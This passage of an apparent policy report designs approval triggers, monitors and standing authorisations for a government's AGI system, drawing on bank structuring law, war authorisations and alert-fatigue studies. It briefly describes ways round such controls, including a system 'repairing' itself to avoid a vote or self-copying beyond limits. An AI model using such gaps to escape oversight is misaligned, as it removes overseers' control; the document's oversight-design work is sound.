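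However, a project could avoid the growth trigger by growing slowly. If its share rose by four points a year, it would reach 44% after six years without setting it off. The level trigger would apply in the fourth year, when the project's share passed one-third.

The growth trigger can also give false alarms. If other agencies scrapped 40,000 old chips, the project's share would jump from 20% to 31% even though the project had bought nothing. If every agency doubled its computing power, neither trigger would apply, because the project would still have 20%. But the project could do twice as much, so approvers should also watch its total computing power.

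### When good projects grow

The main objection to these triggers is that successful, legitimate projects also grow. A system that shortens hospital queues will attract more users and need more computers. Suppose 40 government programmes grow quickly over ten years, and one is part of a plan to seize power. If approvers treated every fast-growing programme as guilty, they would be wrong about 39 of the 40.

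Supporters can reply that requiring approval need not mean refusing most requests. American merger authorities usually let deals proceed after the first waiting period, and ask for more information about only a few in every hundred. Approvers could likewise accept most growth and attach conditions. They might let the project buy its next 5,000 chips if a second supplier could take over the payroll in an emergency, or if opposition legislators could see how much computing power each office used.

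This reply works only if the approvers could realistically refuse. Once thirty agencies depend on the system, blocking a purchase might delay pensions or hospital treatment. Few approvers would want the blame for that, so they would vote yes however worried they were. This is the best argument for acting on growth early, and for requiring a vote before an agency closes the old system that serves as its fallback.

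Even frequent approvals have drawbacks. An approver might ask for a data centre in her own region in return for her vote, and a month's wait could do harm during an epidemic. Growth in resources or influence is weak evidence of danger on its own, so it should lead to a warning and a short delay, while a high level of either should require consent every time.

For the invented government, the rule might read:

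The project must give the approvers 30 days' notice of any purchase, lease or transfer that would raise its share of government computing power by more than five percentage points in twelve months, or double its total computing power in that time. If any three of the seven approvers then demand a vote, the project needs five votes to proceed. Even if no one demands a vote, it needs five votes before its share passes one-third, and again at every five points after that. Computing power counts as the project's if the project can decide how it is used. The project also needs five votes before it spends money that the legislature has not approved, before one office uses more than a tenth of the system's computing power in a month, and before an agency closes its only alternative to the system for work the law requires. The system may not obtain money, computers or accounts, or start copies of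 itself, beyond limits that a named official has approved. In an emergency, the project may rent extra computers for up to 30 days if it tells the approvers immediately.

In the example, the project would have to give notice of nine of its ten purchases, but only three, in months 15, 21 and 30, would automatically need a vote. Splitting an order into smaller ones would not avoid the rule, because it depends on the project's total share.

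The president's office would need a vote to take 30% of the system's computing power, even if the project bought nothing. But a leader might already have enough computing power for what he wants. Holding a million conversations with voters, or ranking 3,000 officials, would use a small part of the original 22,000 chips. The rules on particular uses would still have to cover those requests.

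## How can a rule count many small actions together?

Requests to an AGI system are harder to add up than computer chips, because a log entry is often all that remains of a request after the system has answered it.

If a rule requires approval only for requests above a threshold, and is applied to each request separately, it doesn't limit the total an official can reach through many requests at or below the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 10,000 people, an official could make a thousand requests that each cover 10,000 people, and so cover ten million people without anyone's approval.

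An aggregate trigger counts several actions together instead of judging each alone. It has to deal with two situations. One is structuring, in which someone deliberately divides a task so that no part reaches the threshold that the whole would reach. AI companies have reported this kind of misuse, with people dividing a forbidden goal into tasks that each looked harmless.

The same total can also build up without anyone trying to evade the rule. A housing office looks up tenants whose boilers need replacing, and a transport office looks up car owners for a parking scheme. An official who later opens both files can learn things that neither office set out to discover. A ban on structuring might deter an official who deliberately splits up a large request, but it would not prevent this.

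### Cash above $10,000

American banks have dealt with this problem for decades. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires them to send the government a currency transaction report, or cash report, when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. The reports are meant to help investigators find the proceeds of crime.

The US Treasury set the $10,000 reporting threshold in 1972 and has not adjusted it for inflation, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). An adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

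Some politicians want to raise the reporting threshold. A Senate bill from October 2025 would set it at $30,000, according to Mondaq's *The "Streamline Act" Seeks To Raise Reporting Thresholds*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress on 15 September 2026 that his department was working on increases that would account for how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. The threshold was still $10,000 at the time.

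Near the Mexican border, the government has instead lowered the reporting threshold. In some areas of Texas and New Mexico, businesses such as currency exchanges and cheque cashers must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more until 1 March 2027, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*. The government also encourages them to report customers who seem to be keeping their transactions below $1,000. A lower threshold makes splitting transactions more work, but people can still do it.

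In 1987 the Treasury therefore told banks to add transactions together. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank adds up cash in and cash out separately, across all its branches in the country. Money that arrives over a weekend counts towards the next business day, so someone who deposits $4,000 each day from Saturday to Monday is treated as having deposited $12,000 on Monday.

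Because the window is only one business day, a customer could deposit exactly $10,000 on each of 250 business days, or $2.5 million a year, without triggering a cash report. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a shop or car dealer that receives cash must add up payments over twelve months, but only if they belong to one transaction or to related ones. If a customer pays for an $18,000 boat in monthly cash instalments of $3,000, the seller has to report after the fourth.

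A rule with a one-day window can sensibly add up almost all of one person's cash transactions at a bank. Over a year, the same method would report anyone who spent $200 a week in cash, so a rule with a long window needs other evidence that the payments belong together.

Banks must also decide who counts as the same person. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects the reports, says in *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) that banks should presume separately incorporated companies are independent, even if they have the same owner. But if two companies share an address and keep mixing their money, the bank may conclude that they are one business. A $6,000 deposit by one and a $5,000 deposit by the other on the same day would then require a report. GAO found that banks were still sometimes unsure when to add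 transactions together, and some police agencies told GAO that large combined reports about unrelated people were not useful.

### When splitting is the crime

Congress made structuring a crime in 1986. The offence has no time window, so it covers a customer who deposits $9,900 on several different days to avoid a report, even though the bank doesn't have to add those deposits together. Prosecutors have to prove that he meant to avoid the report.

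The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) shows how hard it can be to decide what prosecutors must prove. In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino. He came back a week later with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report any cash payment over $10,000. The casino provided a limousine and an employee to accompany him, and he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for $9,500 each. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy two, but they cancelled the purchase when staff told them it would require a report.

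A jury convicted Ratzlaf of structuring. He admitted he had meant to avoid the reports, but said he hadn't known avoiding them was illegal. The law at the time punished only people who broke it "willfully", and the Supreme Court decided five to four that the government had to prove he knew his conduct was illegal.

Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that structuring was "not inevitably nefarious". A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week because she fears a tax audit, and other people might worry about burglars or want to hide money from a former spouse. She also cited an old two-cent tax on cheques for $20 or more. The court had decided in 1873 that a man who owed $20 could lawfully avoid the tax by writing two cheques for $10.

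Justice Blackmun replied in dissent that nobody commits this offence by accident, because a person has to know about the reports to evade them. Congress agreed later that year and removed the wilfulness requirement for structuring. Prosecutors must still prove that a defendant split the transactions, knew that banks must report large ones and meant to avoid a report, but they no longer have to prove he knew that splitting them was a crime.

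Blackmun's argument is stronger for officials using an AGI system than it was for Ratzlaf. The shopkeeper was handling her own money and had some claim to keep it private. An official has no similar claim to hide his use of public records from the approvers, and the government can teach him the rule before giving him access.

Intent may also be easier to prove. If an official asks for records on 12,000 people, learns that this needs approval, cancels the request and then makes two requests for 6,000, the log will contain every step. But a more careful official would make the two smaller requests from the start, and would look just like a colleague who works in batches.

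### Twenty-five million reports a year

Banks must also send FinCEN a suspicious activity report when a transaction suggests a crime such as money laundering or structuring. This depends on judgement rather than a daily total. According to PYMNTS, the minimum amount for a report is $5,000 or $25,000, depending on the suspected offence and whether the bank can identify a suspect, but there is no minimum for abuse by the bank's own staff.

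Together the two kinds of report came to about 25 million in the 2024 fiscal year, as figures from FinCEN and the US tax authority, the IRS, show:

| | Cash reports | Suspicious activity reports |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers one | More than $10,000 in a day | The bank's suspicion, usually above a minimum amount |
| Reports in fiscal 2024 | 20.5 million | 4.7 million |
| Average per day | 56,160 | 12,870 |
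| IRS criminal investigations in fiscal 2025 whose main subject had one | Nearly 67% | Nearly 80% |

Suspicious activity reports rose to 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, according to *Where Dirty Money Stops*, the law firm OlarteMoure's summary of FinCEN's annual report.

Investigators open only a small fraction of the cash reports. GAO found that banks and other businesses filed about 167 million between 2014 and 2023, and that law enforcement agencies looked at 5.4%, or about nine million, through FinCEN's online portal. Some agencies also download the reports to their own computers, so the true figure is higher. But even when GAO included several agencies' own systems, it found that agencies used less than 3% of the decade's reports in 2023.

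Almost 89% of IRS criminal investigations in fiscal 2025 had at least one report linked to the main subject, and the IRS cites this to present the reports as essential. But with more than 20 million cash reports a year, many people who run cash businesses will have one whether or not it helps investigators. A better test is how often a report starts a case. The IRS says 11.7% of its investigations began with a report of some kind. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that criticises the system, applies that figure to suspicious activity reports alone and gives 9.2% for cash reports. Even if both figures are right and do not overlap, at least 79% of investigations started some other way.

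There are over four times as many cash reports as suspicious activity reports, yet suspicious activity reports are linked to more of the investigations. This matters for designing a trigger because judgement seems to produce more useful reports than counting does, although a bank may sometimes become suspicious only because the police have started asking about a customer.

An AGI project could not practically have people review this many cases before acting. Banks normally let the transaction go ahead when they file a report, so an unread report creates paperwork but no delay. Under multi-party approval, every request that meets the trigger has to wait for approval.

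### Seizing honest money

The worst harm came when officials treated a pattern of small deposits as good evidence of wrongdoing. The law let the government seize structured money even if its owner had earned it honestly. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, studied these seizures in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017).

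TIGTA could identify the source of the money in 278 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014. In 252 of them, or 91%, the source was legal. Most of the owners ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations. The IRS established tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, TIGTA found no evidence of any offence except the alleged structuring, but the government kept $17.1 million.

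IRS agents usually seized the money because of the pattern of transactions, before interviewing the owner. In 54 investigations the owner gave a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no sign that the agents had considered it. Only one of the 252 owners contested the seizure long enough to get a judge's decision, and she won because the government had missed a deadline.

The IRS stopped most seizures of legally earned money in October 2014. In 2019 Congress limited the agency's seizures for structuring to money that came from a crime or that the owner had split up to conceal a crime other than structuring.

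Agents chose which of these cases to investigate, so the cases do not show that 91% of all people who split deposits are honest. They do show that splitting deposits reveals little about a person's reason for doing it. An aggregate trigger for an AGI system should therefore lead to a vote on the next request, not to punishment for the earlier ones. To discipline an official for structuring, a project should have to prove separately that he meant to avoid the approvers.

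The IRS may have made more mistakes because agencies that helped with a case could receive up to 80% of what the government kept. The people who operate an aggregate trigger should not benefit when it raises more alarms.

### Thirty chairs and a month of car journeys

Governments face a similar problem when they buy things. Suppose an office may spend up to $15,000 without inviting competing bids, and it needs thirty chairs at $600 each. One order for all thirty would cost $18,000, but two orders of fifteen would cost $9,000 each. American purchasing rules have long forbidden officials to split a single need just to stay under a limit. But if the office hires fifteen people in March and unexpectedly hires another fifteen in June, it has two separate needs and may place two orders.

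The word "merely" means an auditor has to work out the buyer's motive. European Union law instead forbids dividing a purchase if the effect is to avoid its purchasing rules, unless there are objective reasons for the division. A government should copy the European version for its AGI system. It would apply to drift as well as to structuring, and the reasons would have to come from the official who divided the work, who knows why he did it.

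Pieces of information can reveal more together than the sum of what each reveals alone. Lawyers have argued this in American privacy cases, and they call it the mosaic argument because a single tile doesn't show the picture. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), police had tracked a man's car by satellite for four weeks. Anyone on the street could have seen each journey, but a federal appeals court pointed out that nobody would have seen all of them. The court noted that one visit to a gynaecologist reveals little, but that the same visit followed a few weeks later by a trip to a baby shop reveals more.

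When the case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012), the court ruled against the police on the narrower ground that they had attached a device to the car. But five of the nine justices wrote or joined opinions sympathetic to the idea that long tracking is different in kind from short tracking. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court decided that police generally need a warrant to get seven days of location records from a phone company. It left open whether they need one for a shorter period.

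The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected in 2012 that courts would struggle to apply the mosaic argument because they would have to decide how many days make a mosaic and whether to add phone records to car journeys. A police officer could not know on the third day whether he would need a warrant by the tenth. Kerr's objection is serious for a judge reviewing a finished investigation. It matters less for an AGI system, which could keep count as it worked and pause before the limit, but somebody would still have to choose the limit.

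### Five hundred people at a time

Suppose the invented government has a rule that requires approval before the system discloses records on more than 10,000 residents. The rule covers ordinary records, such as home addresses and car ownership, that the draft surveillance rule does not restrict. A minister wants a file on all 12,000 people in a port town where the dockers are on strike. He asks four offices to cover 3,000 people each. Each office makes six requests, each for 500 people not covered by any earlier request. Together the offices make two requests a day, so the work takes twelve days.

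| What the rule adds together | Highest count | Needs approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it judges each request alone | 500 | No |
| All requests on one day | 1,000 | No |
| All requests from one office | 3,000 | No |
| All requests in a month with the same purpose | 12,000 | Yes |

Only the last method works, because the others don't combine requests across both days and offices. Even so, the twentieth request brings the count to exactly 10,000, so the system would not pause until the twenty-first, on the morning of the eleventh day. By then the minister would have five-sixths of his file. The approvers should therefore be able to order the offices to delete what they have collected, although officials may still remember some of it.

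The result also depends on how the rule defines "a month". If the offices began on 25 June, they would collect 6,000 people's records by the end of June and another 6,000 in early July, and neither calendar month would reach the limit. A rolling window, which always covers the previous thirty days, avoids this problem.

The example is simple because every request concerns different people. If all four offices had asked about the same 3,000 residents, the count of distinct people would stay at 3,000, but the file on each resident might include an address, a car, an employer and a landlord. Under the mosaic argument, these files could be more intrusive than an address list four times as long. The rule therefore also needs to count how many kinds of record the system has combined about each person.

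A government could instead lower the threshold to 400 people per request. The minister's offices would then need approval immediately, but so would a school district that wanted to write to 500 parents. The minister could still avoid approval by limiting each request to 399 people.

### Choosing what to count

Money is easy to add up because every deposit can be counted in dollars, but requests to an AGI system have no common unit. A list of 500 addresses can't be meaningfully added to a convoy route. The project could keep separate counts of people, messages, money and computing time, but a plan that used a little of each would stay below every limit. For instance, the requests needed to put loyal troops around parliament would barely raise any of the counts.

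A points system could combine them, with perhaps one point for every hundred addresses and twenty for closing a road. But whoever set the points would be guessing, and officials would learn which combinations earned few points. For plans like this, a government would do better to rely on people reporting anything odd, as banks do with suspicious activity reports, and on approval of the final step. Under the draft rule on force, five approvers would have to consent before the system ordered the troops off military land.

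The time window determines how much someone can do without reaching the limit. An official who knew the rule and stayed at 10,000 people per window could cover 3.65 million people a year with a one-day window, about 120,000 with a thirty-day window, and 10,000 with a one-year window. A long window is safer, but it combines more unrelated requests. Using two windows, with a higher limit for the longer one, would stop both a sudden burst and a slow build-up.

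A government with one AGI system has an advantage over a bank on identity. Ratzlaf succeeded at first because each bank knew only about its own cheque. If all forty agencies use the same system and none has its own copy, the system can add up their requests. It would still need information about which agencies were working together. FinCEN's presumption about companies is a sensible starting point. Applied here, it would treat offices as independent until evidence, such as shared staff or a shared file, shows otherwise. People who act together may leave no written agreement, as with investors who buy shares as a group.

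Purpose is the hardest part, because an official could write "urban planning" on one request and "tax research" on the next. The system could try to infer purposes by comparing the requests themselves, but a million requests a day add up to 30 million in thirty days, which form about 450 trillion pairs. If the system wrongly linked only one pair in a billion, it would make 450,000 false links. If it compared only requests for residents' records, and these were one in a thousand, there would be 30,000 requests and about 450 million pairs, so the same error rate would produce about one false link every two months.

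Choosing the unit first therefore makes purpose much easier to judge. It also helps to rely on facts that officials can't easily relabel, such as where the results go and who ordered the work. A clause for the invented government could combine these choices:

> For each purpose, the system must count the residents whose records it has disclosed in the past 30 days and in the past year. Five of the seven approvers must consent before the 30-day count passes 10,000 or the one-year count passes 30,000. Five must also consent before the system combines, for one purpose, more than three kinds of record about each of more than 500 people. Requests have the same purpose if their results go into one file, one official ordered them, or they support the same decision. Records that people gave an office for the task at hand do not count. No official may divide a request to avoid a limit. Anyone who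 suspects that separate requests belong together may tell the approvers, who can order the system to count them as one.

Under this clause, the port town would need a vote on the eleventh day because one minister ordered all the work. If the four offices had each collected 3,000 people's records for their own reasons, they would not need a vote as long as the files stayed separate. If an official then asked the system to merge the files, that single request would cover 12,000 people and need approval.

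He could also print the four lists and merge them himself in a spreadsheet. No count can include work done outside the system, so this gap remains unless a clerk sees him do it and reports him under the last sentence of the clause.

### Who watches the count?

To apply this clause, a monitor would have to record who asked about which residents, for which office and why. If a government used aggregate triggers for force, money and elections too, the monitor would need similar details about almost everything the government did. Its records would show, for example, that auditors were checking a minister's expenses and that detectives were asking about his brother. A leader who controlled the monitor could learn of an investigation into himself in its first week.

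The monitor would also hold the file the clause is supposed to prevent. By the end of the eleventh day, it would have a list of more than 10,000 people in the port town, assembled without anyone's consent.

The system could partly solve this problem by using a secret key to turn each resident's identity number into a code. The same person would always get the same code, so the monitor could count distinct people without knowing their names. Anyone with the key could work out every resident's code and so identify the person behind it, so a court should hold the key and keep it from the monitor's staff.

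But codes don't help anyone judge a request's purpose, because a person or an AI system has to read the request to do that. To get better at recognising a shared purpose, the monitor needs more information about the government's work. One compromise would be to group requests at first only by where the results go and which official ordered them. Reviewers would read the requests in a group only once its count reached 8,000. In the port town this would happen on the eighth day, and they would read sixteen of the about eight million requests the system had received by then. The drawback is that they would never look at a group whose members used different files and took their orders in person.

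The American cash database also shows why copies are a risk. GAO reports that in March 2023 nine federal agencies had agreements to download the data to their own computers. The agencies must log who looks at the data, but FinCEN does not track how they use it. An AGI project should not allow downloads of the monitor's log. It should delete entries after a year, when the longest window has passed, unless a court needs them for a case. The monitor's staff should answer to the approvers rather than to the head of government, and an auditor chosen by the opposition should be able to see every request the staff open.

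## Should approval cover each action or a whole programme?

Most of the draft rules for the invented government require five of seven approvers to consent before the system acts. If a panel of seven spends ten minutes on each case, it can decide about forty cases in a working day. The system receives a million requests a day, so the panel could review one in 25,000. Reviewing all of them would take 25,000 panels, or 175,000 approvers.

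Per-action consent, where approvers must agree to each action before the system takes it, has to be rare. Most requests, such as writing letters for a tax office, need no approval at all. But some work, such as choosing targets in a war or removing intruders from government computers, is too dangerous to go without approval and too frequent to review case by case. For this work the approvers can give a standing authorisation. The risk is that officials will stretch it to cover actions the approvers did not have in mind when they voted.

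### How the 2001 authorisation grew

The US Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force on 14 September 2001, three days after al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington. The law let the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against whoever "he determines" had planned, authorised, committed or aided the attacks, or had harboured those responsible. President Bush's first draft would also have allowed force to pre-empt any future terrorism or aggression against the United States, according to International Crisis Group's *Overkill* (2021), but congressional leaders rejected that.

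The law has no end date and names no country or group. According to testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), Congress voted before it fully knew who was responsible, so it described the enemy in general terms. Later presidents applied the law to situations far removed from the original attacks.

| Date | Use of the law | Connection to the 2001 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | Invasion of Afghanistan | The Taliban government had harboured al-Qaeda |
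| March 2009 | Claim of a power to detain members of "associated forces" | The groups had fought alongside al-Qaeda or the Taliban |
| 2009–2016 | Attacks on groups in Yemen and Somalia | The government called them associated forces |
| 2014 | War on the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria | ISIS had split from al-Qaeda |
| 2017 | Fighting in Niger | The enemies were local branches of ISIS |
| December 2025 | Air strikes in Nigeria | The target was ISIS |

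Government lawyers took the phrase "associated forces", which is not in the 2001 law, from a Bush-era definition of whom the military could hold at Guantánamo Bay. Some prisoners there belonged to neither al-Qaeda nor the Taliban, and once the courts let them challenge their detention, the government needed a legal reason to keep them. Former officials told the International Crisis Group that when President Obama's lawyers used the phrase in court in 2009, the government had not settled what it meant. In 2012 the Defense Department's chief lawyer, Jeh Johnson, defined an associated force as an organised armed group that had joined al-Qaeda's fight against the United States or its partners. The department also used the idea to decide whom it could attack.

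When ISIS captured much of northern Iraq in 2014, officials at first doubted that the 2001 law covered fighting the group. They relied on the president's own constitutional powers until the 60-day limit on unauthorised fighting approached, and then argued that the law did apply. They were not confident that Congress would pass a new authorisation, but a government's doubt about getting consent is a good reason to require it to ask.

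The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) cites the 2001 law for the Nigerian strikes of 25 December 2025, but its opening lists Nigeria among the operations conducted under the president's constitutional powers. The report also records "no change" in the law's scope that year. American forces attacked ISIS in Nigeria again in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *US targets ISIS fighters in Nigeria with series of strikes* (2026).

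Estimates of the 2001 law's reach depend on what counts as using it. *Looking Back* (Bomboy, 2026) cites a Brown University count of at least 22 countries by 2021, while the International Crisis Group counts hostilities in a dozen or more, not all of them clearly under this law. *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* (Dixon, 2026) argues that successive administrations have stretched the law beyond any reasonable reading. Congress repealed its 1991 and 2002 authorisations against Iraq in December 2025, but the 2001 law was still in force in September 2026.

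Congress kept some control, though, and in a 2011 defence law it endorsed the detention of associated forces. Goldsmith (2026), in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF*, writes that Congress has also quietly approved and managed the war on terrorists by other means. He thinks the authorisation matters less now, partly because presidents have developed strong theories of their own constitutional powers. If he is right, repealing it would not by itself end the fighting. Still, Congress usually responded after the president had widened the war, when refusing would have meant stopping an operation in progress.

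### Approving every strike

The Obama administration also tried adding approval of individual strikes to the standing authorisation. Under guidance it made public in 2013, lawyers and senior officials from several agencies reviewed proposed strikes outside the main war zones before the proposals went to the president. Officials normally had to be nearly certain that they had the right target and that no civilian would be hurt.

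Former officials told the International Crisis Group that strikes became more precise. Some also worried that agencies could describe their intelligence in whatever way met the standard. One said the question too often became "How do we do this operation?" when it should have been whether to do it at all. Another thought the careful process made the war easier to sustain.

These are the recollections of unnamed people, but the problem they describe is plausible. An approver who has accepted thirty strikes in a country will probably judge the next one against those thirty, and nobody has asked the panel whether the campaign still makes sense. Even approvers who see each action should have to vote on the whole programme from time to time.

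### Yearly certificates and nuclear instructions

Section 702 surveillance comes closer to this, because the yearly court approval makes the government justify its procedures to people outside the administration.

However, the yearly review does not cap the programme's size. The number of foreign targets grew from about 89,000 in 2013 to nearly 350,000 in 2025. There may have been good reasons for this growth, but the agencies did not have to explain them and win a vote when they reached 100,000 or 200,000 targets.

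President Eisenhower gave a much more dangerous standing authorisation because he feared that a Soviet attack might kill him or cut his communications before he could give an order. In May 1957 he authorised senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, and he approved detailed instructions in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

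The instructions Burr (2001) describes were narrower than the 2001 law. They listed the kinds of attack that would justify a nuclear response, such as a missile launched at the United States from a submarine. They applied only when there was no time or no way to reach higher authorities, and a commander's authority ended once he could communicate with the president or a successor. Eisenhower reviewed drafts himself because he did not want anyone to assume this authority "through accident or misinformation".

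Even so, the instructions left a large gap because they did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces abroad. If Soviet-led forces had overrun the Americans in West Germany without using nuclear weapons, the US commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. Because the instructions were secret, the public did not learn of them until the early 1980s, and outsiders could not point out the gap.

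An AGI system that defends computer networks would also have little time to seek approval, since an intruder may copy a database in seconds. Approvers could borrow Eisenhower's idea of tying the authority to a specific event and ending it when they can be reached, but they should not keep the arrangement secret as he did.

### Do people read the fortieth request?

Asking people for approval more often can make them consider each request less carefully. Hospital computers warn doctors when a prescription might be dangerous, and *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. Overriding them was often right, because many of the warnings did not matter for the patient. But doctors who get used to dismissing warnings may then dismiss an important one.

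Anthropic published similar data in February 2026 about Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's copy of the study, explains that users must approve each action by hand by default. They can also switch to automatic approval. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. It also gives an overall approval rate of 93%.

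A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. If only two requests in a hundred are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%. To measure attention, researchers would need to know how many of the harmful requests people caught. The experienced users may also have been more trusting from the start, or better at choosing safe tasks. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring Agent Autonomy* found that they interrupted the agent more often than beginners did, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5%, so they had not stopped supervising it.

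An approver on a formal panel should be more careful than a programmer at a keyboard, who wants the task finished, usually decides alone and may spend two seconds on it. The approver has ten minutes, does not need the result herself and may have to defend her vote to six colleagues. But a panel with forty cases a day would decide about 8,000 in a 200-day year, nearly all of them harmless, and each approver might assume that somebody else had read the file. The studies of doctors and programmers are therefore a reason to keep the number of cases low, but they do not show how many a panel can handle.

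The government could run its own test of how workload affects approvers' accuracy. Auditors could mix two improper requests a month with the real ones, with the system set not to carry them out. If approvers caught nine out of ten when they had twenty requests a day but only six out of ten when they had forty, they should take fewer requests.

### Terms for a standing authorisation

The International Crisis Group wants Congress to replace the 2001 law with one that specifies where and against whom the president may use force. Only Congress could add an associated force, and the law would expire after two or three years unless Congress renewed it.

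A bill that Representative Tom Barrett proposed in May 2026 shows what such terms might look like. It would have authorised force against Iran for a few purposes, including stopping its nuclear programme and protecting ships in the Strait of Hormuz, but banned sustained ground combat and the seizure of territory. The authority would have ended on 30 July, with up to 30 days to withdraw, and the bill required a report to Congress every 30 days (Jewish Insider, *Swing-district Republican introduces war authorization to limit Iran operations*, 2026).

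A duty to report is weak if nothing happens when a government ignores it. In 2019 Congress required reports every six months on the use of the 2001 law authorising military force, after an ambush in Niger killed four American soldiers whose presence there had surprised many legislators. According to International Crisis Group's *Analyzing Previously Undisclosed Use of Force Reports* (2023), the first reports arrived in March 2022, about 800 days after the requirement took effect. They named some of the enemy groups only in a secret annex, although the list had to be public by law. They also described several of the groups as probably a low threat to the American homeland. That raised the question of whether the authorisation still served its purpose, but nobody had to answer it because the authorisation had no end date.

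A standing authorisation for an AGI system should therefore have a named objective, a list of tools and targets, a cap on total effect, an end date, a duty to report and a right for any one approver to suspend it. For defending the invented government's networks, it might read:

> The system may find, block and remove intruders on government computers, so that public services keep running. It may scan the computers on the attached register, install repairs on them, disconnect them, and close accounts that an intruder has taken over. It may not read private messages, act on a computer that is not on the register, or pass on what it learns for any other purpose. It may not keep more than 2,000 computers disconnected at once. The project must report to the approvers every 30 days on what the system did and which actions came close to these limits. This authorisation ends after 90 days, or as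 soon as a report is five days late. Any one approver may suspend the authorisation. The system may then only disconnect computers, within the same limit of 2,000, until the approvers have met and five have voted to resume. Five votes are also needed to renew the authorisation or change the register.

If the system took 50,000 defensive actions a day, one vote to approve a 90-day programme would cover 4.5 million actions. Reviewing them separately would keep 1,250 panels busy for the whole 90 days.

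The register should leave out the computers that run the AGI system. Otherwise the system could "repair" itself under this authorisation and avoid the vote required by the draft rule on changing the system.

The cap would protect the public from a mistaken defence as well as from misuse. If the system wrongly decided that every computer in the pensions agency was infected, it could disconnect only 2,000 of them before it had to ask for approval. In a real attack, the cap might stop the system from isolating machines fast enough, so before choosing the number, the approvers should ask the security team how quickly past intruders have spread.

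The right to suspend gives one approver a lot of power. An opposition nominee might use it to embarrass the government, and an intruder might try to bribe or deceive an approver into using it during an attack. The draft limits the harm by letting the system keep disconnecting machines during a suspension, and by letting five colleagues end the suspension as soon as they have met to hear the approver's objection.

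Approvers should not rely only on the project's own reports. Forethought suggests software that automatically flags suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body, such as a court or a legislative committee. Such flags could reach the approvers even if the project's managers preferred to wait.

End dates also take up approvers' time, because authorisations have to be renewed. Suppose forty agencies each have five standing authorisations, and each renewal takes half a day. Renewing all 200 once a year would take 100 working days. Renewing them every 90 days would take about 400, which is more than one panel has in a year. Approvers should keep the shortest limits for the most dangerous work and let work such as routine flood forecasting with military satellites run for a year.

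### Home computers and a leaked document

In the seventh week, the security team finds that an intruder reached the health ministry through an official's home computer. The team asks the system to scan the home computers of the 6,000 officials who sometimes work from home. The authorisation includes both the objective and the tool, and the team can argue that a home computer connected to a ministry's network is effectively part of that network. A similar argument brought al-Qaeda's associates under the 2001 law.

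But the home computers are not on the register, so the request falls outside the authorisation and needs five votes. The approvers might agree to a scan that looked only for the intruder's software and covered only the computers of officials who consented. They might also tell the ministries to buy laptops for staff use, which could then go on the register.

A week later, a minister asks who sent a newspaper a document about his expenses. The answer may be in records that the system already scans on registered computers, so an authorisation that only listed tools and targets would not stop him. But this authorisation allows the system to use what it learns only to keep intruders out, and finding a journalist's source does not do that. The minister could call the source an "insider threat" to the network. The approvers should reject that claim unless he has evidence that the source broke into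 something, because the source may be an official who sent a document she was allowed to read. The request would also need separate consent under the draft surveillance rule, since the answer would reveal someone's personal contacts.

### Acting first in an emergency

Some emergencies will fall outside every standing authorisation and leave no time for a vote. The usual solution is to let an official act first and ask for approval within a fixed time. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, for example, the attorney general can start certain wiretaps in an emergency but must apply to the surveillance court within seven days. If the court refuses, the government generally may not use what it learned about Americans unless there is a threat of death or serious injury.

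The earlier drafts already have emergency terms for some cases, such as a missing child or a faulty model. For other cases, a general clause might read:

> If waiting would probably cost lives or cause serious, irreparable damage, a named duty officer may let the system act without the approvers' consent. The officer must tell the approvers within an hour, and the action must stop after 72 hours unless five of them have voted to continue. If the approvers refuse, the project must stop at once, reverse what it can and seal the results. Nobody may use sealed results, even to justify a new request, except to prevent death or serious injury. This clause does not allow anything the rules ban, any attack on people, or any transfer of model weights.

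The exclusions matter because a later refusal cannot undo some actions. The project can reconnect a computer, but it cannot bring back someone a drone has killed or recover a copy of the weights from another country.

Suppose the police report a bomb threat at a railway station and have the system read the messages of 300 people who were nearby. The messages show that one man has been selling untaxed cigarettes. The approvers learn that the threat was an old hoax, which the police could have identified in five minutes, and refuse consent. The tax office must not use the messages, even as a reason to start watching the man. If it could, an official would gain from inventing an emergency even when the approvers later refused consent. The project should also record which officers saw the messages and keep those officers off any later case against the man.

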